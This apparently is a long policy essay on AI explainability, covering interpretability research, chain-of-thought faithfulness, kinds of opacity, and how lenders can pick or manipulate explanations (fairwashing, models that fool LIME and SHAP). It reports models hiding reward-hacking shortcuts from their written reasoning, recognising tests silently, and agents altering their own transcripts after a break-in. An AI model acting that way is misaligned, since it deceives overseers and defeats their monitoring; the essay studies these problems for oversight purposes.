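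In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence, and that most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs have related ones that grew out of each other. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023 researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by their most generous measure.

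If this holds up, it is a big change. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* also reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), a forum writer who broadly admires the work, regrets that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs, though some techniques probably do.

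Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, so the few per cent that remain unexplained still number in the tens of thousands. Even a perfect label for every neuron would not explain why the model gave a particular answer, because the labels would not show how the neurons combine to produce it.

A newer approach translates activations directly into English instead of breaking them into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train the first copy to describe an activation in writing, and the second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the score. Leaving out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training should push the first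 copy to include it. Anthropic's plainer account of the method, *natural language autoencoders*, reports that the descriptions are not insightful at first but become more informative as training goes on.

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The company found cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but did not write this anywhere, so no one could have found them by reading the transcripts.

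However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful, or even readable. The two copies could in principle learn to use phrases that help rebuild the numbers but mislead a human. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. An auditor would have to do the same, because a wrong description can be as fluent as a right one.

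The Jacobian lens, another tool, has similar trouble. It lists the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers by averaging over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version, which did better in their tests, mostly works by discarding groups of activations that give poor readouts, and it filters out spurious words afterwards. But somebody has to decide which readouts are spurious, and an auditor would want to know how they decided.

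In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. For years it had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is going well enough that Anthropic uses it to build monitors, which it runs on its products. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

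*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier. So two of the best-placed teams in the world have stopped putting most of their effort into complete explanation. Complete explanation may still be possible, and Cammarata's results are a reason to keep trying, but a legislator would be unwise to write a rule that depends on it.

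### Can experts trust a model's written reasoning?

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the easiest evidence to use, since anyone who knows the language can read it and a second model can scan large amounts of it. The model also draws on the earlier steps when it writes the later ones, so they can affect its answer.

A model does a great deal of computing that never appears in what it writes. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. One way to test this is to add a hint to a question, check that the hint changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, a reader would get the wrong explanation of the answer.

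*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google made one model's reasoning less faithful by accident. In training, a model can take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Google penalised such shortcuts, and in this run the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

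Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and left out 11. It mentioned about 80 of the later 126 and left out 46. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have counted slightly fewer shortcuts, even though the total had risen.

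Training strengthens whatever raises the score. A model can escape a penalty on its reasoning by giving up a shortcut or by leaving it out of the text. The text looks equally clean either way, but leaving the shortcut out keeps the points it earned. Rewarding explanations because they look thorough or reassuring should cause the same trouble, since a model can learn to write explanations that only look that way. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

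This was one small run that did not feed into any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over. The evidence that the penalty reduced mentions of shortcuts is fairly convincing, though, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. Reading the reasoning was still useful, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts even at the end. A regulator would learn more from the developer disclosing whether it had trained on the reasoning, because a clean transcript means little without that information.

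Written reasoning can also become less informative without any such penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning contains. The benchmark that measures this ability did not exist when Google released the model, so even complete disclosure at launch would have left it out.

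After AI agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, outside experts worked mainly from the agents' own transcripts, parts of which the agents had altered, and could not question the main model involved. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, cites this as a reason to examine the model's activations as well, but accepts that the tools for doing so in such a case are still at an early stage.

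### Which kinds of opacity can disclosure cure?

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks an explanation. Shallow opacity means that someone could explain the system but does not. A bank may tell a customer only that "the system has decided", even though its staff could look up the reasons. Standard opacity, or the black box, means that the experts do not know the reasons either. Deep opacity means that nobody could find them out.

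His argument for deep opacity is based on data rather than on the inner workings of models. Suppose a hospital wants to publish anonymous patient records and asks whether anyone could ever identify the patients. The answer depends on methods that nobody has invented yet and on other data sets that might one day be combined with this one. Many organisations have published data they thought was safe, and ingenious analysts have then identified people in it.

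By this criterion, the workings of a frontier model currently have standard opacity, because experts cannot explain them fully but nobody has shown that they never will. Some questions about a model do seem deeply opaque, such as what people could get it to do with tools and instructions that don't exist yet. A full description of its circuits would not answer that question, just as a full copy of the hospital's records would not show who might identify the patients.

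In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asks where disclosure would help. He distinguishes six kinds of opacity, drawn from five arrangements for governing AI and one from nuclear governance, which people propose as a model for AI.

| Kind of opacity | Where it comes from | Rost's example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps something secret | COMPAS, a tool that informs criminal sentences in US courts | Yes |
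| Complexity | There is too much for reviewers to get through | More than 1,250 AI medical devices with US authorisation | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal principles into technical rules | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | The field has no reliable way to verify the thing that matters | AI capabilities, compared with the centrifuges that nuclear inspectors count | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects a test and adapts to it | Frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates | No |
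| Self-referential | An organisation writes its own rules and judges its own compliance | Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies | No |

COMPAS is the easy case because it is a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess if its maker handed it over. It predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers do. Epistemic opacity is harder to address because an evaluator can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one, whereas a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges. Rost classifies this kind of opacity in his table as one that disclosure cannot fix, but in his text he groups it with the kinds that better information or institutions can reduce. The table seems closer to the truth, since publishing more test results would not prove that a model lacks an ability.

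Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Rost concludes that even full access to the weights and training records may not tell an evaluator how a model will behave in use. That is fair, but it does not mean experts can explain nothing. Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6's activations and found cases where it recognised a test without saying so. Outside evaluators could look for this too if they had the same access, but not if they had only the published test scores.

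Self-referential opacity comes from the lack of an outside forum, and a legislature can create one. It has little to do with whether anyone can understand the model.

Rost offers the typology only as a set of hypotheses, and he made all the ratings himself. The worst ratings went to voluntary commitments, which cover the most capable systems but also have the weakest institutions, so his six cases cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of weak institutions.

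### When partial understanding is enough

Optimists about interpretability reply that oversight rarely needs a complete explanation. Overseers usually want the answer to a particular question, and experts can sometimes provide it without understanding the rest of the model. For example, to check whether a model is behaving well only because it has noticed a test, researchers can look for the internal signals that accompany that recognition, weaken them and see whether the model behaves worse. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, names earlier work on test recognition in Claude as an influence on the team's change of direction.

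Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" material that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and then report that it now fails questions on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models treated this way. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining individual neurons helped show how. A regulator could use a finding like that to help judge whether the developer's claim is true, without understanding anything else about the model.

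Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in a modified model with the same neurons in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained in. In this case publishing the weights does help, provided that the auditor gets both versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar result on a benchmark in which automated auditors investigate an intentionally misaligned model. Auditors given text translations of the model's activations did better than those without them, and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misbehave.

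Overseeing an AI system does not always require understanding how it works, and other methods are sometimes more effective. Shone and Dunlap found that a classifier trained on labelled examples usually detects harmful text better than individual neurons do. Such a classifier may be just as opaque as the model it monitors. Rost points out that a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without knowing how it works inside.

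The optimists' examples mostly show researchers finding something in a model, often something that had been planted there. An auditor needs only one well-tested result to show that a model still holds knowledge its developer claimed to have removed. Showing that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour is harder, because the auditor would have to know that the search had covered everything relevant, and no current method can establish this. Partial understanding is therefore much more useful to a court deciding whether a company's statement was false than to a regulator deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

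## Can an organisation choose explanations that mislead?

Unlike researchers who search a model for hidden knowledge, a bank that has refused someone a loan may be less willing to give her a true explanation, especially if she could sue it for discrimination. Yet the bank normally chooses the method used to explain the refusal, and often the data that the method uses. Several explanations can be technically correct, so the bank can give her the one that suits it best without lying.

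### One refusal, three explanations

The Shapley value of a feature, meaning one piece of the input such as income, is its average marginal contribution over every order in which one can add the features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the formula for feature i as

sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here N is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

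A model needs a value for every feature, though, so none can really be absent. One solution is to pick a comparison applicant, called the baseline, and use the baseline's values for the features treated as absent.

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1, a refusal, only if the applicant has a low income and lives in postcode B. It refuses a woman who meets both conditions. The baseline is someone with a good income who lives elsewhere. As with the earlier lender, whichever feature changes second triggers the refusal, so income and postcode each score 0.5.

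A second baseline could be someone with a good income who also lives in postcode B. The applicant and this person share a postcode, so switching it never changes the output. Switching income moves the output from 0 to 1 in both orders, so income scores 1 and postcode scores 0. The applicant's lawyer might prefer a third baseline, someone just as poor who lives elsewhere, which gives postcode a score of 1 and income a score of 0.

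| Baseline applicant | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Good income, lives elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good income, lives in postcode B | 1 | 0 |
| Low income, lives elsewhere | 0 | 1 |

All three rows satisfy the rules that make Shapley values attractive. The scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's, and a feature that the model never uses gets zero. But a feature that the model does use can also get zero. The postcode does in the second row, although the same woman would have got the loan if she had lived elsewhere. If most residents of postcode B belong to an ethnic minority, a court would want to know that the postcode affected the decision.

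*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) connects such scores to psychological research on contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why this rather than that?" On this view, none of the rows is false. The second explains why the bank refused her but not her richer neighbour, and the third explains why it refused her but not an equally poor person across town. The bank misleads her if it reports "income 1, postcode 0" without saying whom it compared her with.

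Some versions of the method err in the other direction. They average the model's output over people in the data who share the features present so far, instead of using one baseline. Features are often correlated, so one that the model ignores can get credit for the effect of one that it uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and this version still gave those seven non-zero scores. A bank could appear to be using race when its model ignores it, so the bank may have an honest reason to reject a method that makes it look bad.

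### How much choice is there?

American credit rules expressly allow lenders some choice in how they explain a refusal. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* required lenders to give the principal reasons but did not prescribe one method for selecting them. If the refusal is based on a credit score, the lender may cite the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. It may instead compare her with all applicants, or use another method that gives substantially similar results.

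The two comparisons can produce different main reasons. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 15 for length of residence. If people who only just passed average 30 on each, she is 10 points short on income and 15 short on residence, so residence is the main reason. If all applicants average 45 on income and 32 on residence, she is 25 and 17 points short, so income is the main reason. The letter would probably mention both factors here. But the regulator advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and if a lender scores thirty factors, the choice of comparison group could determine which four appear.

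Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this problem affects post-hoc explanations in general. Developers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation. But when a bank explains a decision to a customer who may challenge it, their interests conflict, and the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the comparison data. Bordt and colleagues also argue that in complicated models, a decision has no single true reason against which anyone could check the explanation.

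Experiments suggest that an organisation can choose from a wide range of explanations. For one person in US census data, a method based on Shapley values gave a large score to age, while another method gave its largest score to capital gains. On records of diabetes patients, two models made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but the explanations for those matching predictions could still differ considerably. On a breast cancer data set, explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from explanations of a model trained on random labels.

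Bordt and colleagues also examined counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. They found more than 100 for each person in German credit data with twenty features. The woman in the loan example has at least two, since she would have got the loan with either a good income or a different address. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected customer to double her income, rather than admit that belonging to the favoured group would have been enough. Choosing between true counterfactuals is not always dishonest, since a customer may find it easier to raise her income than to move house, but she can't tell whether the bank left out the address for her benefit or its own.

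A company could search for a model that is accurate enough and happens to have a convenient explanation. *X Hacking* (2024) tests this with standard software that automatically builds and compares many models. The search often finds several candidates, but it may not find a suitable one in a reasonable time, and the apparent importance of some features is hard to manipulate. A feature that dominates every accurate model will be hard to hide this way.

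### Explaining an unfair model with a fairer one

In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues coined the title term for promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair. They asked whether a company facing complaints from a group of people could explain an unfair model by presenting a fairer-looking one that mostly made the same decisions.

Aïvodji and colleagues trained one complex model on census records of 32,561 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000, and another on records of 6,167 offenders in Florida to predict who would reoffend within two years. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often the model predicted a given outcome. For each model, they used a program to search for short lists of if-then rules that copied the model's decisions but treated the groups more equally. From the lists with no more than half the model's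 unfairness, they picked the one that copied its decisions most closely.

On the census data, the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points in the model's decisions and 5.8 points in the rule list's, although the two agreed on 90.8 per cent of people. On the Florida data, the racial gap was 17 points in the model's decisions and 8 points in the rule list's, and the two agreed on 74.8 per cent of people. An auditing tool that ranks features by influence placed sex second in the census model but last in its rule list, and race fifth in the Florida model but thirteenth in its rule list.

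An auditor who compared the Florida list with the model's actual decisions would find a mismatch in a quarter of cases, which should arouse suspicion. A single complainant can check only her own case. Aïvodji and colleagues therefore also made separate explanations for individual women and black people who had received the worse prediction from the models and whose closest matches in the data showed an unequal pattern. For each of the 2,634 women, the search found a list that agreed with the model about her and showed no unfairness among similar people. For each of the 285 black people, it found one at most half as unfair as the model.

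A misleading explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. In the deterrence condition, it lowers q, the chance that a breach comes to light, because the people with the most reason to complain no longer suspect anything.

Testing a tailored explanation on new people may not expose it. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that misleading explanations can also work for people outside the original group, and even for other models. They expect detection to be difficult in practice, but propose calculating how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that copy a model well. This would at least show an auditor how much room the company had to choose a misleading one.

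### Hiding bias from an explanation method

A dishonest company can also leave the explanation method alone and change the model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) examines two popular methods that create artificial variations on a person's record, run them through the model, and fit a simple formula to the results. Many of the artificial records look unlike any real person's, so software can learn to tell them from real ones. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated when given real records but not when given artificial ones.

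The experiments used records of 6,172 Florida defendants from a study of COMPAS, data on 1,994 American communities, and records of 1,000 German borrowers. The original models decided entirely by race in the first two cases and by sex in the third. The disguised versions were meant to make an irrelevant feature look decisive instead.

The disguise nearly always worked on LIME, which ranked the irrelevant feature first in every test case for the defendants and the communities, and in 91 per cent of cases for the borrowers. The disguised models still made the same decisions about real people as the discriminatory originals.

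SHAP was harder to fool. With one irrelevant feature as a decoy, the disguise removed race or sex from the top of SHAP's ranking in 84 per cent of cases for the defendants, 85 per cent for the borrowers and 100 per cent for the communities. With two decoys, the figures fell to 67 per cent for the defendants and 71 per cent for the communities. Fooling SHAP also changed the models' decisions, which matched the originals' in only 91 per cent of cases for the defendants, 80 per cent for the borrowers and 75 per cent for the communities. The one-decoy disguise for the communities fooled SHAP every time partly by sacrificing agreement with the original model.

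Slack and colleagues built these models themselves, so their experiment shows that the manipulation is possible, but not how many companies do it. A company would also have to know which method an examiner will use, because disguises designed for LIME failed against SHAP. Better methods may help too. When *Rule of Thumb* (2026) compares methods on models crafted to mislead, SHAP ranks race first in 4 per cent of explanations, LIME in none, and the newer method in about 90 per cent. However, a company that expected the newer method might design a disguise for it as well.

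### Would a simpler model solve the problem?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Rudin argues that organisations should avoid post-hoc explanations and make important decisions with inherently interpretable models, which people can follow directly. In the loan example, the bank would show the applicant its rule of refusing anyone who has a low income and lives in postcode B, so nobody would need to argue about baselines. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether such decisions ever require a black box, and criticises most people who use machine learning for not even trying to build an interpretable model.

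Some of Bordt and colleagues' results suggest that simple models can be only slightly less accurate than complex ones, although the researchers were not testing this. Lower accuracy is the usual objection to simple models. On the German credit data, a standard statistical model that people can read fairly easily was 74 per cent accurate, against 76 per cent for a complex one. On the diabetes data the figures were 71 and 74 per cent. These data sets are too small to show how much accuracy simple models lose in general, but a bank that insists on a black box should have to show what it gains from the extra complexity.

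Rudin's proposal requires the bank to disclose the model and let someone verify that this model makes the decisions. Without that check, the bank could abuse the proposal as Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated, since their misleading explanations were also short, readable rule lists. A simple model also doesn't help if it is kept secret, as the secrecy around COMPAS illustrates.

Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research on the question. *Birds look like cars* (2025) has since examined image-recognition networks that explain a classification by pointing to similar pieces of training images, called prototypes. Someone with full access to such a network can alter it to make the prototypes uninformative. This is a problem for networks that people call interpretable because one component is readable, but it matters much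 less for a list of five rules, where the reader sees the whole model.

The proposal would also do little for general-purpose AI. Nobody knows how to build a chatbot that has the abilities of a frontier model and whose workings people could read like a list of rules. A regulator could still forbid lenders from using a chatbot to decide who gets a loan.

### Could the law fix the method?

A legislator could require every bank to use the same explanation method and baseline, and so the same row of the table. The rule would have to be very detailed, and outsiders would need enough access to confirm that each bank had followed it.

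SHAP fills in absent features from a sample of other people's records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that repeated runs with different samples can give different explanations for the same decision by the same model. A bank could rerun SHAP until it got an explanation it liked, unless the law fixed the sample or required an average over many runs. The law would also have to cover how the bank prepares its data. According to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), a company can change how important race appears by grouping racial categories differently, even when an auditor runs SHAP.

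Cryptography could make checking easier. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a protocol in which a company commits to a particular model without revealing it, then proves to a customer that it calculated an explanation correctly from that model. This prevents the company from inventing an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the method was a good choice. The second row of the table would pass, because the calculation is correct. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point: even if an auditor can reproduce a reported explanation, the company may have selected it from many others.

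Fixing the explanation method in advance also lets a dishonest company prepare for it. Small, unannounced changes to the method's settings may not be enough to catch the company. Slack and colleagues designed their disguise for one setting of SHAP's comparison data, and it worked equally well when they changed the setting in either direction.

Another option is to require organisations to disclose the data instead of a selection of reasons. A Colorado law will do this from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The list would at least show the woman in the example that the model had her postcode, but not how the model used it. She might also miss the postcode among the hundreds of items listed.

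### Letting the other side do the calculation

Bordt and colleagues point out that even checking whether an explanation fits a model requires permission to submit cases and see the decisions. Someone with that permission hardly needs the company's explanation. In the loan example, an examiner could submit the four combinations of income and postcode and work out the rule from the results. Twenty yes-or-no features would give more than a million combinations, so she would have to sample them. She can test for discrimination more directly by running her own set of applicants through the model and comparing refusal rates between groups.

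The experiments on LIME and SHAP showed that a model can recognise artificial records, so it could also behave well for an examiner who submits strange ones. An examiner testing the bank's model should therefore use realistic cases and compare the answers with decisions the bank has already made. Rejected customers could start checking the model without the bank's permission by pooling the decisions and explanations it sent them, although the volunteers may not be representative.

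With access to the code and training data, an examiner could also look for a built-in disguise, retrain the model with other settings and see whether the explanations change. Whether auditors can get such access depends largely on their legal powers. Even with access, Bordt and colleagues argue, she could not prove that one explanation was the correct one, and few examiners would have the staff to go through everything a large team had built.

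The examiner can also choose which explanation to present. If she works for the applicant, she may present only the third row of the table, which attributes the refusal entirely to the postcode. That is less dangerous than leaving the choice to the bank alone, because a judge could hear both sides. The bank's row shows that the applicant would have got the loan with a better income, and the third row shows that a different address would also have been enough. Given both rows, the judge can work out that the model refused her because of the combination of income and postcode.

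## Can the public use the explanations it is given?

A judge who hears both the bank and the applicant can compare their explanations of a refused loan, but most applicants never reach a judge. They read the bank's letter on their own and have to decide whether it is true, whether the refusal was fair, and what to do next.

### Why organisations may owe people explanations

Organisations might owe people explanations even if explaining never restrained anyone. In 2009 Washington, D.C. tried to improve its schools by using a complex, proprietary model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the results. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

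The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses this case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people need to be able to look after their own interests inside institutions they cannot avoid. She calls this informed self-advocacy, and it includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and challenging mistakes. A teacher who does not know what IMPACT rewards can do none of these things. The right to an explanation also applies to private institutions if people cannot realistically do without what they provide.

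Vredenburgh asks for a plain description of the rules and the main reasons for them, along with information about what tends to produce the outcome the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. She does not ask for an account of every calculation, because she thinks something is a right only if the people who must provide it can bear the burden. Evidence that something went wrong is usually not enough to act on. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs and was turned down for all of them after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known they had grounds for one.

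Making a description of a complex model simple enough for the public to understand may make it inaccurate. To address this, Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts and advocates, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

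Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community, rather than to the person a decision concerns. On his view, people who govern others must have a good purpose, follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, and any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they do. He imagines a town that secretly picks a hundred litter constables at random and keeps no record. When one of them orders a resident to pick up some litter, the resident cannot tell the constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

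He applies the same standard to companies that govern, for example by deciding what people may post online. They need to be able to explain which rules a system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and who is responsible for it. This is much less than a full account of a model's inner workings, so the gaps in interpretability research barely weaken his argument.

One objection is that results matter more than reasons. Most patients would choose a more effective drug over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that researchers can test a drug in trials, and that doctors and patients want the same thing. Neither is true when a judge uses an algorithm to decide whom to jail before trial, since nobody can know what a detained defendant would have done if released. The reply is less convincing for lending, because a bank can at least check whether the people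 it accepted repaid.

Other philosophers doubt that people have a general right to an explanation. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (summarised in MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2025) that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Explanations could still help in particular cases, and how much they help depends partly on how well ordinary people can understand them.

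### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

Researchers in explainable AI rarely test their claims on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers in the field and found only 128, or 0.7 per cent, that did. The keyword search may have missed some, but even if the true number were ten times higher, more than 90 per cent of the papers would still lack such a test.

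In the best-known test, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

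In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were.

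The last two apartments were unusual ones, chosen to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though seeing it should have helped them spot the problem. On the other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people did best with no model. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave much the same results.

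Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the formula almost disappeared. A clear explanation therefore does not always make people less critical, but it may when they see it before they have thought about the case.

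That model was far simpler than today's AI systems, which can explain themselves in fluent prose. Earlier research reviewed in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding written explanations without checking whether they are accurate or even consistent. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose. The experimenters had told them that the system was right about 76 per cent of the time. The study's statistics imply that it had only about 27 participants.

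Larger collections of studies are somewhat more encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. The gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that comparing studies with and without explanations cannot establish cause. People can also improve on this measure by copying a good AI more often, so the gain does not show whether explanations helped anyone catch an error. In studies that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

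In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for the mixed results. They re-analysed 74 earlier studies according to whether participants found out the right answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair did about 0.3 standard deviations better. The second estimate rests on only 24 results, the true effect could easily be zero, and none of the studies deliberately varied the feedback. Still, it makes sense that people learn when to believe an explanation by finding out when it was wrong.

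A refused borrower gets no such feedback, because she receives one explanation of one decision and never finds out whether she would have repaid the loan. She does have a stronger motive to look for mistakes than a study participant paid a few dollars to guess apartment prices, and hardly any of these studies tested people contesting a decision about themselves.

### "Had your income been higher"

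A counterfactual explanation, such as the income that would have got the applicant her loan, seems to avoid most of these problems, because she does not have to understand the model. To find one, a program reruns the model with one or more entries in her record changed, keeping fixed anything she cannot alter, such as her age, and looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. The company does not have to reveal the model or its training data. Supporters also argue that counterfactuals give people back some control over their lives, because someone who knows how to reverse a refusal can make plans.

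In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but she thinks it also gives the organisation more power over them. The applicant learns what to do but not why, so she cannot judge whether the demand is reasonable. Whoever designed the system chose which possible changes to mention. If the applicant badly needs the result, she has little choice but to obey.

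Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to estimate which children are at risk, and tells parents what they would have to change to keep their child. It might tell them to be on time for appointments, get psychiatric treatment or move house. Parents would do almost anything on the list, including things that made no sense to them. A human official can make such demands too, but parents can argue with an official. When people comply with an algorithm, they also make its predictions look more accurate, which makes the algorithm harder to reform. The advice also attributes an unfavorable decision to the person's shortcomings and never to flaws in the system.

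Some of this is true of any expert advice, and a parent might reasonably prefer a puzzling instruction to none. The objection is strongest when the rule itself is the problem. If a bank refuses people from postcode B because most of them belong to an ethnic minority, telling one of them to move house is accurate and useful to her, but it leaves the rule in place for everyone who stays. The advice can also go out of date if the bank changes its model before she can follow it.

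Publishing full details of the model would let outsiders examine the rule, but Pamuk worries that only experts can read them. Government officials often do not understand the systems they use, so they turn to specialists, frequently from the company that built the system. Those specialists decide what to simplify and leave out, and neither voters nor officials can easily check them.

Pamuk illustrates this with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to help decide which reports about children to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods, paid for outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the staff at work. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its scores, which had less effect in practice only because staff distrusted the scores. Pamuk complains that this remained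 a dispute among academics and that the county never defended its choices to the families concerned. Her criticism seems to undervalue transparency a little, since hardly anyone could have challenged the designers' account without the county's openness.

### Justifying the whole system

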